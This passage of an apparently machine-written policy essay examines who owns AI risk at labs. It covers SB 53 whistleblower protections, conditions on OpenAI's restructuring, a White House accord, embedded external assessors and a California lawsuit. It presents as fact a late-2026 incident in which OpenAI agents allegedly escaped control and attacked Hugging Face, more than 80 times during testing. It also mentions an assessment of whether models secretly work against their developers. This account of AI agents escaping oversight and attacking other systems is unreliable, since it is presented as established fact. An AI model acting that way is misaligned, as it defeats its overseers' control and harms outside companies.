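Legislators have a good case for leaving the choice to companies, because labs are organized differently and the risks change quickly. A legislator who had assigned AI risk to one function in 2021 might well have picked the staff who review fairness, and the law would then have been little help with agents that break into other companies' computers. The British approach avoids much of this problem, because a company can move a responsibility to a different executive when circumstances change but must always keep a record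 of who holds it. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU makes an individual executive liable in this way for a model's risks.

### The employees whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules are more specific about staff. They protect "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. This definition clearly includes a preparedness tester or a security engineer. It may not include a capability researcher who notices a danger by accident, a policy researcher, or a responsible-AI reviewer who works only on fairness. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, so an outside tester working in the lab has none under this law.

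A company assigns its employees' responsibilities, so it could change whom SB 53 covers by rewriting job descriptions. An alignment researcher whom managers moved to product quality might lose the law's protection. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report a violation of the law. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a grave danger that may not be illegal, the kind of warning safety researchers are most likely to give.

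Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Anyone who makes a report is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Officers and directors, except those implicated in a report, must receive quarterly summaries of the reports, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Risk staff therefore have a legal route to the board that does not depend on their managers' goodwill, although the board may not act on the reports.

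SB 53 protects reports to only a few recipients: the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect conversations with a researcher at an outside nonprofit, such as those Mikita Balesni had with Ryan Greenblatt before OpenAI dismissed him.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest case of public officials choosing an owner for AI risk applies only to OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI accepted safety conditions.

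The Safety and Security Committee had to remain part of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the corporation's board. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

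These conditions require a committee and give it some independence and a power, but they make no individual liable. They also let the company choose which staff prepare the evidence the committee reads. If preparedness staff and research leaders disagree about a test, executives can still decide whose version goes into the briefing.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies accepted a looser arrangement, a one-page accord that is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

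The accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to "empower an internal team" to make sure the monitoring works and problems get fixed. It is also to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of directors who receive reports from everyone else. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces this wording. The wording does not specify which department supplies the internal team, whether that team can stop a release, or to whom its leader reports, so a company could use security engineers, preparedness staff or internal auditors and still comply.

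The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility that governments might later turn the measures into law. If they do, the companies' current arrangements would probably become the model, much as personnel managers' grievance procedures came to define fair treatment for American courts.

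### OpenAI's embedded assessors

When OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside organizations on November 16, 2026, it said the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sam Altman had made a stronger promise in September, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access".

The four agreements differ considerably in subject and in how independent the work is likely to be.

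| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI controls which employees may speak freely to the assessors |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
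| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one embedded assessment in full. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

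The terms also strengthen OpenAI's board. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can complain directly to the committee if it has problems with access. Directors who otherwise depend on management's briefings will have a second account of how good the company's alignment tests are. The public will get a less complete version, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information.

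Before the agreements, Apollo Research published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which explains why access matters. It argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An assessor who sees only models and test scores would not know, for example, whether monitors cover every use or how staff respond to an alarm.

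Critics make a similar complaint about the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

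Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say over what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the agreements support the magazine's description. The objection is weaker than it seems, because companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. The important difference is that American law makes it an offense for executives to mislead a financial auditor, and no such law protects Transluce or Apollo.

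OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which will be a fair test of the reply. That assessment is supposed to include information on how test results inform release decisions, which nobody outside the company has yet been able to examine.

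### California's suit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI announced the agreements, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, that it failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it misled the public by describing its testing as strictly controlled. No court has tested his allegations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

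OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also says it has cooperated with California's attorney general, who accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

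Bonta relied mainly on general law rather than AI law. He sued under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and under public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. The deceptive practices law could give voluntary promises legal force. If a company tells the public that it has robust controls, as the White House accord commits it to have, and a court finds that it did not have them, the promise becomes evidence of deception.

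The law on business practices allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading statements as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

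A court order or settlement could specify who at OpenAI answers for risk. The state wants a judge to make the company stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance, and the terms could name who must see that this happens. In 2019 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion and agreed to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent board committee could remove. The officers had to review new products for privacy risks, and they and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, with penalties for false statements. A similar order would give some group at OpenAI authority that the company couldn't take away by reorganizing, but nothing in the case so far indicates which group.

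Even without such an order, the suit puts pressure on particular people. It names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business, so the Foundation, whose committee can halt a release, is also accused of failing to control the testing. The complaint names no executives, but it reserves up to 100 places for defendants the state may identify later. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, outsiders may learn which staff warned of the danger and who overruled them. OpenAI's lawyers will also have a strong reason to review every internal policy that safety staff write. Plaintiffs can cite any policy the company breaks, so the lawyers' review could make the policies more accurate or just make them vaguer.

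### Whether mandated roles become formalities

A company that does not want a risk officer can obey the law by appointing a weak one, which may be why Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no gain in safety at banks that had to add the role. A company can also leave the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $200 billion in assets, went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer and failed in March 2023. The vacancy may not have caused the failure, because the bank was exposed to rising interest rates before the post became vacant, but it shows how little the bank's daily operations depended on the role.

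Protected roles have a similar weakness. A law can stop an employer from dismissing a data protection officer for unwelcome advice without making anyone ask for that advice. In 2023 European regulators surveyed these officers and their organizations and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no improper instructions, but the regulators also found some with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management.

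Personal liability is harder to ignore because the executive faces the fine personally. But it can still produce paperwork instead of safety. British executives have to show that they took reasonable steps, and the easiest way to do that is to keep extensive memos and meeting notes. In an AI lab, making one executive liable might also encourage others to leave the whole subject to that person.

The drug industry's quality unit is less likely than these roles to become a formality because a batch cannot leave the warehouse until the unit approves it, whereas a loan goes through if a bank's risk officer stays silent. Production managers therefore have to deal with the unit whether or not they respect it. Even this power fails if the unit approves everything, and American inspectors regularly cite drug makers whose quality units do not follow their own written procedures. The unit's power matters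 because these outside inspectors have the legal right to check its work.

A legislator could write the same rule for AI by forbidding a lab to give a new model to employees or customers until a named unit had approved it. The unit would have full jurisdiction over release, wherever it sat on the organization chart. A drug inspector can compare a batch with a written specification for strength and purity, but an AI unit would have to defend a rejection with benchmarks that often give conflicting results. An inspector would find it just as hard to show that an approval was wrong.
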